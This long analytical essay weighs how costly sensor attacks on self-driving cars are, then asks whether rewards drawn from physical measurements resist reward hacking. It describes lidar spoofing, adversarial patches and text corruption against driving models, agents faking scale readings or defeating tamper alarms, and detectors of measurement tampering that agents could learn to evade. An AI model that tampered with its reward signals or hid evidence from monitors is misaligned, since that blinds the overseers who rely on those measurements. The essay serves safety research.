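| Sato and colleagues, 2023 | Nine lidars | 10 m | |
| Jin and colleagues, 2025 | Lidar, by electromagnetic interference | | |
| Sato and colleagues, 2025 | Lidar on a car at 60 km/h | 110 m | $2,300 for parts, plus $11,400 for laboratory equipment and a laptop |
| Burbano and colleagues, 2025 | Robots that read text | | |

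The two lidar prices can't be compared directly because the 2015 figure leaves out laboratory equipment, while the 2025 paper lists it separately. The parts for attacking a moving lidar from 110 metres in 2025 cost about fifty times as much as those for attacking a stationary one from one metre in 2015. The largest expense in 2025 was a $6,700 signal generator, which the researchers chose because it let them try many settings. They say a $200 to $400 device could replace it after some engineering work, which would reduce the total from $13,700 to about $7,400 or less.

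The table omits the cost of this engineering work. Nine people from two universities designed the 2025 system, which combined optics, electronics, machine learning and motor control. At a salary of $60,000 a year, or about $5,000 a month, two weeks of one engineer's time would cost more than all the parts.

Aiming is also a large part of the work, because at 100 metres an error of one degree moves the beam about 1.7 metres off target. In the road tests, the researchers also tried a cheaper version with one laser instead of two. It removed only 63% of the pedestrian's points at 20 to 30 metres, compared with 97% for the full system, which made the attack much less likely to work.

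The attacker also has to get close to the target, often with a clear view of the sensor, which adds a risk of discovery that doesn't exist in a laboratory. Most lidar experiments took place within 15 metres. An attacker that close to a busy road would have to set up equipment in view of passing drivers and their cameras.

Researchers can also repeat trials more easily than a criminal could. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues rented a private road, kept other people away and drove past their device repeatedly, adjusting it as needed. A criminal would have to find a similar place and buy the same model of lidar, or practise on strangers in traffic. The papers report success rates for systems that had already been tuned, so those rates exclude earlier failures.

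Legal risk can rule out an attack that is technically easy. Petit and colleagues chose to study lidar and cameras partly because radar, satellite positioning and tyre-pressure sensors use licensed radio frequencies in the Netherlands, so testing attacks on them would have required a licence. Someone who transmitted on those frequencies without a licence on a public road could be prosecuted for the transmission alone, and for much more serious offences if a crash followed.

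An attacker who follows a published design needs much less expertise, but still has to aim the equipment, get access and take on the legal risk. The 2015 price is therefore a reasonable guide to the cost of parts for a bench demonstration, but it doesn't help much in estimating the cost of making a particular car misread a particular road.

### False signals compared with altered objects

Altered objects need no power supply, tracking system or electronics. A printed sign or sticker costs very little to produce. Most of the expense is in finding a design that works from different distances and angles and in changing light. If the design depends on the details of one detector, the attacker must also obtain that detector or a close copy, and a software update may make the object useless.

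False signals require more of the attacker's resources during the attack, because the attacker or a working device has to stay in place. A laser that tracks one car affects only that car, whereas a roadside sign can affect every passing vehicle with vulnerable software, even after the attacker has left.

Physical objects used in an attack are easier to discover than lasers. Anyone can see a strange sign, photograph it and take it down, and it may carry evidence of who made it. Infrared laser light is invisible to people and leaves no visible trace on the road once the device is gone. A camera recording might still show an altered sign, while a lidar recording of a pedestrian hidden by a laser may contain only scattered points.

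False signals and altered objects also require different defenses. Better sensor hardware, such as a lidar that marks its pulses distinctively, can reject a false signal, but it will still accept light reflected from an altered object because that light is real. Developers have to defend against altered objects by improving the software that interprets the sensor data, or by comparing the data with another source, such as a map of the road's signs.

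## From a false reading to a wrong action in whole vehicles

Most of the hardware experiments did not test a whole vehicle. In a self-driving car, several programs run between the sensors and the brakes, and any of them can cancel an error or make it worse. Security researchers therefore distinguish component-level results, such as hiding a pedestrian from a detector, from system-level results, which depend on what the whole vehicle does.

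A false reading may or may not change how the whole vehicle drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but could have no effect on a complete driving system. It also cites an attack in which patches on the road surface made an automated lane-keeping system leave its lane before a driver would have had time to react.

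### Three conditions for a ghost car

Zhang and colleagues analysed 121 papers on sensor attacks to find out how far the resulting errors spread through a vehicle's software. In the usual design, perception software finds objects in the sensor data, and tracking software links each object's positions over time. Prediction software then estimates where the object will go, planning software decides what to do, and control software steers and brakes. For each attack, the researchers drew a graph of how one error leads to the next and noted the conditions needed for an error to get through each step.

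A lidar attack, for example, can make a car brake for a vehicle that isn't there. Whether the car brakes depends mainly on how precise the false reading is, how long it lasts and how near the false vehicle appears.

Precision is how closely the error matches what the attacker intended. The false points have to appear in the right place and look enough like a vehicle for the detector to classify them as one. Attackers rarely know exactly which sensors and algorithms a car uses, and weather and aiming errors distort the result.

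The error also has to last. Driving software is built to handle occasional false detections, so a vehicle that appears for an instant may have no effect. If an attack works in 90% of lidar frames and each frame is independent, it works in six frames in a row only 53% of the time. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment on prediction software in which keeping an error going for six frames was much harder than causing it in one. But tracking can help the attacker, because once the software has accepted a false vehicle as real, it may fill in the gaps when the vehicle briefly disappears.

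Finally, the ghost car has to be close enough to require an immediate response. Creating a ghost within about five metres is very difficult with a modern lidar, since a real object at that distance returns a dense cloud of points. A moving ghost farther away could also work if the prediction software predicts that it will cross the real car's path. The attacker then doesn't have to fake a nearby object, but has to make the ghost move convincingly over many frames.

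Even a precise, lasting and nearby error may cause no harm, depending on the situation. A car that fails to detect a stop sign and drives through an empty junction breaks the law but hits nobody.

Ordinary engineering can cancel errors too. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, smooths the paths of detected objects before predicting where they will go, and may make no prediction for an object that is hardly moving. In 2024, Lou and colleagues placed objects around a parked car so that an approaching vehicle misjudged the car's position, predicted that the car would move and braked hard. According to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo would not predict any movement for a parked car, so the error in position would not make it brake.

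The graphs record expert judgment and contain no probabilities, so they can show where an attack is likely to fail but not how often. Two experts drew each graph separately and then settled their differences. Fifteen researchers later checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on every measure of accuracy, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represented uncertainty. The review leaves out cars driven by a single trained model instead of a chain of separate programs.

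### Sensor fusion as a cost to the attacker

Most self-driving cars combine data from several sensors, a method called sensor fusion. If an attacker removes a pedestrian from the lidar data, the camera may still detect the pedestrian. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization (working out where the vehicle is) against a system with sensor fusion. The other 55 might still work against such a system, but their published success rates aren't evidence of that.

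Some attacks get past fusion by deceiving several sensors at once. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which researchers designed a physical object that both camera and lidar software failed to detect. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) cites later work on objects that interfere with cameras, lidar and radar together. An attacker using a single object doesn't have to coordinate several devices, but the object's shape and surface have to work against every sensor.

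An attacker can also exploit the way the software resolves conflicts between sensor readings. Hallyburton and colleagues altered only the lidar data, but placed the false points where they matched the camera image, so the lidar determined the combined result. Shen and colleagues sent false GPS signals when a car's localization software relied on GPS more than on its other sensors. The resulting position error was large enough to take the car off the road.

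Delayed sensor data can have a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar by one second relative to the camera in recorded driving data, a widely used fusion program missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Because they added the delay to the recordings, the experiment shows that the software is sensitive to delay, but not what it would cost to delay a real car's lidar.

Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 studies and also found that few tested sensor fusion. They argue that attackers can exploit the redundancy meant to keep a car safe, although they tested their own combined attack on a camera and a lidar only in simulation. The evidence suggests that fusion makes most attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. How much harder depends on how the software weights each sensor, which an outsider may not know.

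Cars could also check their sensors against those of other cars. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes that neighbouring vehicles share their lidar data. The lasers demonstrated so far affect only one car at a time, so an attacker would need several coordinated devices to give all the cars the same false picture. A single altered object might still fool several of them, however, and an attacker might also use the sharing itself to send false data to other cars.

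### Cars driven by a single model

Several 2026 studies cover end-to-end driving systems, which Zhang and colleagues left out. In these systems, a single trained model turns sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and braking, with no separate tracking program where engineers could add a rule to filter out objects that flicker in and out of view.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested two such models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the driving simulator CARLA. Both models combine cameras with lidar, but the researchers disturbed only the camera images. They imitated the blur that sound can cause in a stabilised camera and the coloured stripes that electromagnetic interference can cause, and they also added false objects digitally. In the worst case, the driving score fell by 99%. Disturbing the images only some of the time was enough to cause severe failures.

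These results count against the idea that a clean sensor can make up for one under attack. But a low driving score can come from violations or from failing to finish the route, because the score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation. A car that finishes the route after hitting one vehicle (a factor of 0.6) and running one red light (0.7) scores 42%. A car that gets stuck near the start also scores very low, even if it hits nothing. The attacks aimed to disrupt driving in general, not to cause a particular action, and the test used a single 1.1-kilometre route.

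*Off the Rails* (2026) tested patterned patches on recorded driving scenes. In one scene, a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four models, while a random pattern left the collision rates unchanged. Across a larger set of scenes, the patch raised the rate of dangerous near-collisions for one model, DiffusionDrive, from 4.9% to 22.8%. The two results use different measures, but success in one scene is weak evidence of how often a patch would endanger a car elsewhere.

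Other systems use the vision-language models described earlier. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) placed patches on a bus shelter and a billboard in CARLA. Three models recommended the unsafe action the researchers had chosen, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian, in 73.5% to 76.0% of the images. Without a patch, the models made inappropriate recommendations in 3.8% to 6.3% of images. The failures lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive images, or about three to four seconds.

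These figures count only recommendations, and a separate safety check could still reject a recommendation to drive at a pedestrian before the car acted on it. Designing each patch also took about 6,000 queries to a model, which would be difficult for an attacker who couldn't get a copy of the model.

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) corrupted the written instructions given to NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models, not the sensor data. They changed capital letters, scrambled words and added typing errors without changing the meaning. In simulation, this made the car deviate substantially from its path in up to 72% of trials and increased collisions. A simple text filter prevented much of the damage. An attacker needs access to the text that reaches the model, although faulty speech recognition might produce similar errors by accident.

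All four studies used simulated or recorded driving, so they don't measure how often an attack would succeed against a car on the road. They do show that a single model can be fragile in ways that a chain of separate programs may not be.

### Altered signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered traffic signs consistently fooled the sign-recognition system of a commercial car in real driving conditions. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), the study of commercial systems mentioned in the previous section, examined whether such attacks also work on other cars.

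They tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 but did not reveal which result belonged to which model. They reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign with stickers and used each method with two publicly available detectors to design the stickers, which gave six altered versions of each sign. Not every car could recognise both signs, so there were 30 combinations of car and altered sign.

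| Car | Remembers detected signs | Altered stop signs that worked | Altered speed-limit signs that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0 of 6 | Sign not recognised by this model |
| 2 | Yes | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 3 | Yes | Sign not recognised by this model | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | Yes | Sign not recognised by this model | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked (6.7%), while the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against detectors the attacker had not used to design the stickers. Those two worked in all three runs, so an attacker who happened to choose the right car and stickers could have relied on the attack. One of the three methods had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original test, but it failed against all four cars in this one.

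Wang and colleagues showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still registered the sign because they had stored the earlier detection.

This memory, which makes a real sign harder to hide, also makes a false one easier to plant. Suppose a car has *m* chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds each time with probability *x*. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time:

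probability of hiding a sign = *x*^*m*

To make the car register a false sign, it has to succeed only once:

probability of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*

If an attack works half the time and has five chances, the probability is about 3% for hiding a sign, which requires all five to succeed, and 97% for faking one, which requires only one success. When Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to measurements of one hiding method, its success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. The calculation treats the chances as independent, which probably exaggerates the difference, because an attack that works at 20 metres is likely to work at 19 as well.

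Memory doesn't explain all the results from the commercial cars. Car 1 had no such memory, yet none of the six altered stop signs fooled it, while car 2, the only car that was fooled, did have it. Wang and colleagues couldn't inspect the software, but suggest that car 2's manufacturer may have adjusted it to avoid false alarms, or may have been using an older detector.

The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, at 5 miles per hour. On the cars, the researchers tested only attacks that hide a sign, so the prediction that faking a sign is easier rests on calculations and tests with research software. They judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to its driver. This is a better guide to real risk than a test of a detector alone, but it doesn't show whether a car would have failed to stop.

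### The San Francisco traffic cones

In July 2023, members of a San Francisco activist group called Safe Street Rebel stopped driverless taxis run by Waymo and Cruise by putting traffic cones on their hoods. The taxis generally stayed where they were until somebody removed the cone. The group was protesting a proposed expansion of robotaxi services, which California's regulator approved that August.

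A traffic cone costs perhaps $20 in a shop, and the activists could pick one up in the street. They needed no electronics or knowledge of the cars' software. They faced some legal risk, because they had to walk up to a car covered in cameras and Waymo called the protests vandalism. The protests left the companies with stranded cars and other drivers with blocked lanes. The success rate is unknown, because the evidence comes mostly from videos and press reports, which don't give a reliable count of failed attempts.

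The cone changed the physical world, so the sensors could have worked perfectly. The software probably treated the cone as an obstruction, and stopping for one is sensible.

An attacker can make a car stop more easily than make it do something else, because designers make cars stop in response to many kinds of danger and uncertainty. The attacker needs to create only one of these, and doesn't have to do it very precisely. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which ordinary objects at selected places near a simulated car's route made its planning software brake or take a detour unnecessarily. To keep a car moving towards a real obstacle, an attacker has to defeat every sensor that might detect the obstacle, and keep doing so until it is too late for the car to brake.

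*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested both goals in CARLA by falsifying data that cars share with one another. When the false data placed an obstacle in the car's path, the car braked unnecessarily in 9 of 12 runs and lost about half its speed within a second. When the false data shifted the reported position of a real stopped vehicle out of the car's path, the car braked late in 4 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction. The paper's own defence detected the false data in all 22 runs.

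Steering a car to a chosen place is harder still. The attacker has to create an error of the right size and direction, and keep adjusting it as the car moves and its software corrects its course. The activists who kept taxis in place with cones couldn't have used them to send a taxi down a particular street.

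## Whether rewards taken from physical measurements are harder to fake

When a car's sensor gives a false reading, the car may brake or swerve. If a learning agent's reward comes from a sensor, a false reading can also teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Some researchers nevertheless want AI systems to learn mostly from measured results.

### Silver and Sutton's proposal, and a reply

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 paper by David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Silver led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

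Silver and Sutton object that human raters score a chatbot's advice during training before anyone has acted on it, so an agent can't earn reward for a strategy whose value the raters fail to see. They propose "grounded" rewards, which come from the effects of the agent's actions. A health assistant's reward could depend on its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A system for limiting global warming could earn reward based on carbon dioxide measurements.

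People would still help choose the measurements. In Silver and Sutton's sketch, a neural network calculates the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. The combination is then adjusted according to how satisfied the user is, so a small amount of human feedback can guide a large amount of learning from measurements.

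Silver and Sutton's proposal is mainly about what agents could achieve, and they don't claim that measured rewards are harder to fake. Their argument for safety is mostly that a faulty reward function could be corrected. For example, if an agent rewarded for making paperclips began to use up the world's resources, signs of human concern could lead to a change in its reward function before the agent went too far. They add that physical experiments take time, which may slow an AI system's self-improvement. They concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

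In a 2025 reply, AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that future systems will probably learn this way, but argues that their rewards would lead to harmful behaviour even if every instrument worked. An agent rewarded for its user's heart rate, sleep and steps might earn the most reward by forcing the user to exercise. Using feedback to choose among a hundred such signals doesn't help if every combination leads to harmful behaviour once a capable agent pursues it. Byrnes accepts that developers can currently fix bad rewards as they find them, but expects this to fail with an agent that can foresee the correction and hide its behaviour.

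One commenter on the reply suggested that developers will have to solve the problem anyway, because agents that cheat on their rewards may never become very capable. Neither side offers an experiment. They disagree largely about whether people will notice a bad reward while they can still change it. Silver and Sutton don't explain in their sketch how people would notice if the agent hid the evidence.

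In Byrnes's example, the user actually takes the steps, so the agent exploits the reward without faking anything. Faking a measurement can also be cheap. Researchers fooled a fitness tracker with a five-dollar speaker.

### A robot paid by a weighing scale

The word "grounded" covers more than physical measurement. Silver and Sutton's examples of grounded rewards include exam results, profits, "likes" and a user's report that a cake tasted good. A count of likes is stored in a database, and someone with access to it can change the count without touching anything physical.

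Calling a reward "physical" can conflate three properties: the measured quantity is physical, the path from the instrument to the reward number is protected, and several independent instruments agree. A reward can have any one of these without the others.

Suppose a robot picks apples and puts them in a crate on a scale. The scale sends the weight to a computer, which includes it in the robot's observation and gives the robot a reward of one point per kilogram.

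Because the reward depends on a measured weight, the robot earns nothing by writing a persuasive report about the harvest. But the reward can still be subverted through all four channels. The robot can change its physical surroundings by putting stones in the crate or pressing down on it. If stones are lying under the tree, they may be an easier way to earn a point than apples. An outside attacker can disturb the scale's electronics, alter the reading before it reaches the computer, or overwrite the score.

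Engineers could protect the path by securing the connection and running the reward program on a computer that the robot can't reach. Altering the data or the score would then require a break-in. But the program would still reward the robot for stones or for a false weight from a disturbed scale. Lidars that mark their pulses also protect the signal that reaches the instrument, but a scale can't mark the weight of an apple.

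A camera that counts apples would add an independent check, since stones raise the weight but not the count. A second scale under the same crate would help only against a fault in the first, because both would weigh the stones. A single break-in may also compromise all the instruments that share a cable. As with sensor fusion in cars, one well-made object may cause false readings on every instrument. For example, a convincing fake apple of the right weight would pass both the camera and scale checks.

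| Property | What becomes more costly | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity is physical | Earning reward with words or a false report | Stones in the crate, a disturbed scale, altered data, an overwritten score |
| The path is protected | Altering the data or overwriting the score | Stones in the crate, a disturbed scale |
| Independent instruments agree | Disturbing one instrument, or using stones that only the scale accepts | Fakes that pass every check, and the program that combines the readings |

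None of these properties helps if the reward is based on a badly chosen quantity. A robot rewarded by weight can fill the crate with unripe apples while the scale, the computer and the camera all work as intended.

### Robots scored by cameras

A direct test would be to train the same robot with rewards from different kinds of measurement and count how often it cheated on each. The closest evidence comes from robots scored by cameras. A camera is a physical instrument, but computing a reward from an image takes far more interpretation than computing one from an object's measured weight.

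OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) first described the simulated robot hand, mentioned earlier, that only appeared to grasp an object. The robot could mislead the people judging it with an ordinary movement, without access to the software or the camera. They saw only one view, so a second camera at the side would probably have exposed the trick. Because the camera was simulated too, the case shows a weakness in the judges, not in a physical sensor.

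Human judges also see only a small part of what an agent does. In another task from the same project, a simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments. The judgments took less than an hour to make, while the figure practised for about 70 simulated hours.

Developers have since begun to replace the human judges with models that score video of a robot against a written instruction. *RoboReward* (2026) tested such models on recordings of real robots and found none that did well across all tasks. Its own 8-billion-parameter model narrowed the gap to human-provided rewards in training a real robot. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that rewording the instruction can change the reward for the same physical movements.

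*Robometer* (2026) introduced a competing model. In a robot learning test, RoboReward's model often classified failures as successes, while Robometer correctly identified 18 successes and had no false positives. But Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack* that Robometer makes a similar mistake on other tasks.

Their robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They trained some policies in simulation on Robometer's scores and others on the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had moved. They ran both kinds on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each kind.

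| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of the middle drawer | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with a correction (described below) | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer's scores raised the robot's success rate but also nearly tripled how often it opened the wrong drawer. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the wrong-drawer errors.

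This happened because of how Robometer scored the starting policy's attempts in simulation. Successes averaged 0.64, attempts on the wrong drawer 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. Most attempts achieved little, and their average, calculated from the published rates, was about 0.18. Training makes an outcome more common if it scores better than the attempts it can replace. Successes and wrong-drawer attempts therefore both became more common, replacing attempts that achieved little, even though successes scored slightly higher.

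Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time, but this fell to 54% when the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure obscured this weakness because wrong-drawer attempts made up only about a sixth of the failures.

Luo and colleagues used the same rule to make predictions about a second task, stacking a red cube while ignoring another cube. The rule predicted trouble in one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, training on Robometer raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. In the other two, the share fell from 18% to zero. Across both tasks, the rule predicted correctly in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training.

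To make the correction, a program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position after each attempt, then redraws the scene and has Robometer score the new images. In those images, opening the wrong drawer looks the same as doing nothing. The correction requires an exact record of every object, which a simulator has but a robot learning in a real kitchen doesn't.

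In these experiments, Robometer wrongly scored accurate images of an open drawer, without any tampering. The results support part of the case for measurement, since a reward based on the drawer's position left much less room for error than a model's judgment of a picture. They don't show that such a reward would be harder to fake, because the robot had no way to interfere with the simulator's record of the position. On a real cabinet, the arm could reach the position sensor and might be able to tamper with it.

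### Why a tampering alarm may not be enough

Engineers could fit the scale with a tamper alarm and penalise the robot whenever the alarm goes off. *Environmental goals*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, argues against relying on this.

The entry imagines a system that should put an apricot on a plate. A person watches and presses a reward button when they see one there. The system could also get the reward by making a cheap fake apricot, pressing the button itself, changing what the button does, or taking control of the signal that delivers the reward. The designers want a real apricot on the plate, but training responds only to the signal.

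This may go unnoticed while the system is weak. In the entry's toy model, the system's actions are limited at first, so it can get the reward only with a real apricot. When the designers relax the limit, easier ways appear. As with Cohen's magic box, the system's experience up to that point fits either explanation of its reward.

Suppose the designers add a second signal, *Q*, to detect interference with the reward. *Q* also depends on a device and a connection somewhere in the world. If the system's range of action keeps growing, it will eventually be able to interfere with *Q* too, along with any further alarm added to guard *Q*. For the apple-picking robot, a seal on the scale works only as long as the robot can't replace the seal.

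The argument depends on that growth, since a robot bolted to the floor two metres from the alarm may never reach it. The Arbital entry assumes the growth because its aim is to find methods that keep working at any level of ability. It doesn't estimate how much effort the system would need to defeat each new alarm, so it rules out a permanent solution but not a useful delay.

Designers could also use *Q* temporarily, to train the system. They could widen the system's range of action in stages, use *Q* to mark fake rewards in the early stages, and then switch it off to see whether the system still avoids faking. Nobody had tried this when the entry was written. In a signed remark, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, calls the approach worth trying but worries that the system might learn only to avoid interfering with the button, and then do nothing if somebody else interfered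 with it.

### What failed tampering leaves behind

Several instruments can reveal tampering even if none of them is tamper-proof. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, an essay that accompanies a 2023 research paper, describes a hypothetical case in which two cameras watch a diamond. If an AI system falsifies only one camera's recording, the two recordings disagree. If it honestly tries to protect the diamond and fails, both recordings show the diamond missing. A disagreement is therefore evidence of tampering, although completely successful tampering would leave no such evidence.

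*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a detector could learn from failed tampering attempts to recognise successful ones. Each example is a text with several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome that the detector doesn't receive in training. In a trusted set, the measurements are always right. In a larger untrusted set, they sometimes disagree, and sometimes they all indicate success when the outcome was failure, which the researchers call a fake positive.

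One dataset consists of short programs in which a robber and a protector act on a virtual vault containing a diamond. Three measurements test for the diamond's hardness, its shine and the word "Diamond" in a description of the contents. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has already altered the other two checks.

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements from the text. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones with conflicting measurements. Finally, they applied the probe to cases where every measurement indicated success.

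They scored it by how likely it was to rank a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues later repeated two of the tests in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025).

| Dataset | Measurements | Training examples | Result for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Hardness, shine, description | 25,000 | 0.95 in 2023, 0.985 in 2025 |
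| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Bank's website, call to the bank, transaction records | 3,825 | 0.86 in 2023, 0.961 in 2025 |
| Properties of edited text | Three features of the text | 5,313 | Better than simple methods, but far from the best possible |
| Correctness of computer programs | 5 to 10 tests of each program | 113,560 | Worse than simple methods |

A score of 0.86 means the probe ranked about one pair in seven wrongly, while 0.985 means about one in 67. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in how the underlying model was trained explain their higher scores, and they warn against comparing the two sets of results directly.

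The probe did worst on the dataset closest to everyday work, which contains programs that pass their tests but are wrong. This dataset was hard because the language model was poor at predicting the test results and because failed tampering in it doesn't leave strong evidence. The edited texts also lack such evidence. The method thus depends on failed attempts leaving clear traces. Whether they do depends on the instruments and the task, so designers can't assume it.

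Daniels and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need conflicting measurements. It trains two classifiers that both fit the trusted examples but must disagree on some untrusted ones, so one may learn to recognise the measurements and the other the true outcome. The method came within 0.01 of the probe on the diamonds and clearly beat the simple methods on the stories. Such a method might still help against an agent too skilled to leave failed attempts.

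No AI system tampered with anything in these datasets. People wrote the vault actions by hand, and GPT-4 wrote the stories and judged what an auditor would find. An agent trained against a detector might look for kinds of tampering that the detector misses, and these experiments don't measure how quickly it would find them.

Related work gives some reason for concern about detecting tampering. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed finding the normal explanation for readings that show a safe diamond, then checking whether it still holds in each new case. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors of unusual internal activity and found that none worked on every model and task. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*,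 report that attackers can design inputs that trigger harmful behaviour while the model's internal activity looks normal. Their detector uses a different signal and still worked on models altered to evade detectors that monitor internal activity, but they tested it mainly on planted backdoors and not on measurement tampering.

Many tasks may also lack suitable instruments. The essay on the benchmarks gives the example of an AI system running a power plant, which might buy electricity and resell it instead of generating any, or falsify the meters. The plant's owners could check for either with other measurements. But a later reviewer doubts that reliable, overlapping measurements exist for most of the important work people want from advanced AI, and the essay concedes that research may be hard to break down into results that are measurable soon afterwards.

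### Fixed attackers and agents that improve

An extra instrument adds work for an outside attacker with fixed skills and equipment. If such an attacker has a 30% chance of falsifying each of three fully independent instruments, the chance of falsifying all three is 0.3³, or 2.7%. In another 63% of attempts, the attacker falsifies only one or two, and the disagreement between readings may reveal the attack.

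If an agent improves until it can falsify each instrument's reading 90% of the time, it falsifies all three readings in 73% of attempts, and the readings disagree in only 27%. Going from one instrument to three cuts the agent's chance of success by only a fifth, whereas it cut the outside attacker's to about a tenth. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever skill raises the chance of success on every instrument, and the protection shrinks further if one method works on all of them.

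The agent may also get thousands of attempts during training, while an attacker at the roadside may get one. The agent can learn from being caught. The essay on the benchmarks notes that an agent has an incentive to avoid leaving evidence of tampering, so over time the developers may see fewer of the failed attempts that their detector needs. They could produce examples of tampering themselves, but these may not resemble what the agent would do.

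Redundant instruments can also fail to show whether the agent or an outsider interfered with them. If the agent stops a thief from falsifying the scale, the signs of attempted tampering may look the same as if the agent had made the attempt. The essay acknowledges that its approach can't yet distinguish these cases. A developer who penalised both would discourage the agent from defending its instruments.

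Greater ability doesn't necessarily lead to tampering. Byrnes expects that an agent trained with a reward button would probably come to want the button pressed, and might seize it, but wouldn't necessarily cut into the wall to reach the wire. By the same reasoning, the apple-picking robot might come to value a high reading on the scale and leave the reward program alone. One commenter thought this fragile because a slightly more capable agent might trace the reward one step further back. The formal models predict that kind of input tampering for an agent that maximises reward, but the button example doesn't show whether trained agents become reward maximisers.

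As an agent improves, it may get better at its task as well as at tampering. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that developers may end up with systems that corrupt measurements if tampering with sensors is easier than achieving the goal. As in Ring and Orseau's calculation, the incentive to tamper depends on how tampering compares with honest work. A robot that learns to pick apples twice as fast has less to gain from using stones instead, even if it could also fool the camera.
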